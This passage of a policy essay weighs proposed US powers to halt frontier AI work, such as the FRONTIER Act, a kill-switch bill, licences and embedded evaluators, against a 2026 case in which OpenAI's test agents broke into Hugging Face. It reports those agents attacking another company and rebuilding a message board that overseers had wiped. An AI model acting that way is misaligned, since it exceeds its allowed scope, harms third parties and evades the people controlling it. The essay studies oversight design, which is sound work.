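These powers can be compared by asking how each would have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face if it had already been in force in spring 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May.

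| Arrangement | Earliest likely date | Power on that date |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | Before the models were trained | Refuse, or require a more secure test environment |
| Licence to release | None | None, because the agents were in internal tests |
| FRONTIER Act | 20 July, with a report due by 23 July | Suspend the tests or the models' development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 20 July, with a report due by 4 August | Order a shutdown, if the testing exception didn't apply |
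| Embedded evaluator who can halt work | May | Stop the tests and alert an agency |
| Protected whistleblower | May | None, but could alert an agency |
| Public decision record | May | None, but would name whoever let the tests continue |
| Publicly written constitution | None | None |

The May dates are optimistic, because an evaluator or whistleblower might have missed the significance of the traffic, as OpenAI's engineers did. But an outsider would have had no deadline to meet and more reason to ask about it.

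OpenAI could have argued that the AI Kill Switch Act didn't apply because the agents were in a structured test. Homeland Security could have replied that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test. The draft is dated 13 July, so its sponsors probably hadn't considered this case. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that they presented it only days after OpenAI's disclosure.

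The FRONTIER Act fits the incident better because it covers internal use and requires a report on any loss of control. The 72-hour reporting deadline would start running once OpenAI knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, probably on 20 July. If the Commerce Secretary had served a provisional order on 23 July, it could have lasted until 6 September. A final order issued on 6 September could have run until 5 December. The Secretary would have needed to find a real risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and OpenAI could have disputed that finding because the attack caused nothing close to that much harm.

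Such an order would not have prevented the attack, and OpenAI stopped some of the work without one, but the order would have changed who decided when to resume. It would have stated the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary, not OpenAI, would have judged whether the company had met them. That could have mattered because, according to the UN panel's account, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and the agents built a new one within days once testing resumed.

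Only a licence to train could have set conditions early enough to prevent the break-in without relying on someone to notice a warning sign. Even then, the agency would have had to think to check the test environment.

### Capture

Any official with the power to stop a model will attract lobbyists. The FRONTIER Act gives that power to a cabinet member whom the president can fire. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, but the bill requires no notice when the Secretary receives a verifier's warning and does nothing. Such inaction is the most likely sign of capture, so it should be the easiest to see. Congress could require the Secretary to explain each refusal in writing.

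Dividing enforcement power also helps. The bill lets state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue over violations of reporting and audit rules, so a company would have to win over many officials instead of one. The attorneys general still couldn't issue an emergency order.

### Does the government know enough?

A regulator needs people who understand frontier models, but AI companies can pay them far more. Broadband Breakfast reports that the June draft would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years. A single developer that the FRONTIER Act classes as "very large" spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, more than thirty times as much.

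The regulator doesn't have to match that spending, because checking a claim usually costs less than building a model. It can also make the company pay for tests the regulator designs. The shortage is a better argument for a well-funded agency, or for private verifiers, than for leaving each company to judge itself. Even with private verifiers, the government needs experts who can recognise a bad one.

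### Secrecy

Some information about a dangerous model would help attackers or rival companies, so the public can't see everything a regulator sees. The FRONTIER Act lets companies redact their published reports but requires them to justify each redaction, and it gives the Commerce Department access to the full versions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting a company keep a record's contents secret, but never the fact that the record exists.

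The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a company could be under an emergency order for up to 45 days without the public knowing. Congress would know about the order, which is some protection, but voters couldn't judge it.

### Would developers move, or lose to China?

A licence or emergency order could apply to any model sold in the United States. Companies warn that strict rules will push AI development abroad, but a developer that moved would still want American customers. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would also bind a company's affiliates and successors, so the company couldn't escape an order simply by handing its model to a foreign subsidiary. Moving is also expensive, because frontier training depends on enormous data centres and scarce chips. The rules are weakest against a foreign company that trains and uses a model entirely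 outside the United States.

The harder objection is that a Chinese developer might overtake an American one that had to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. If the fear is justified, a long halt could put the most dangerous technology in the hands of a government its citizens can't remove.

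A short halt gives up much less of the American lead. If American companies are six months ahead, a 45-day order against one of them uses up at most a quarter of that lead, and its American competitors can keep working. The government can also protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, but it has not done so consistently. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. It would be strange to approve those sales and then refuse to inspect American models for fear of losing to China.

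A long pause would need an agreement with other countries. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the United States to seek one, but it gives little indication of whether China would accept. Rivals have allowed inspections before, as when a 1987 treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, though the largest data centres are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city. Software that runs on fewer chips would be much harder to find, so an agreement would probably have to begin with the largest training runs.
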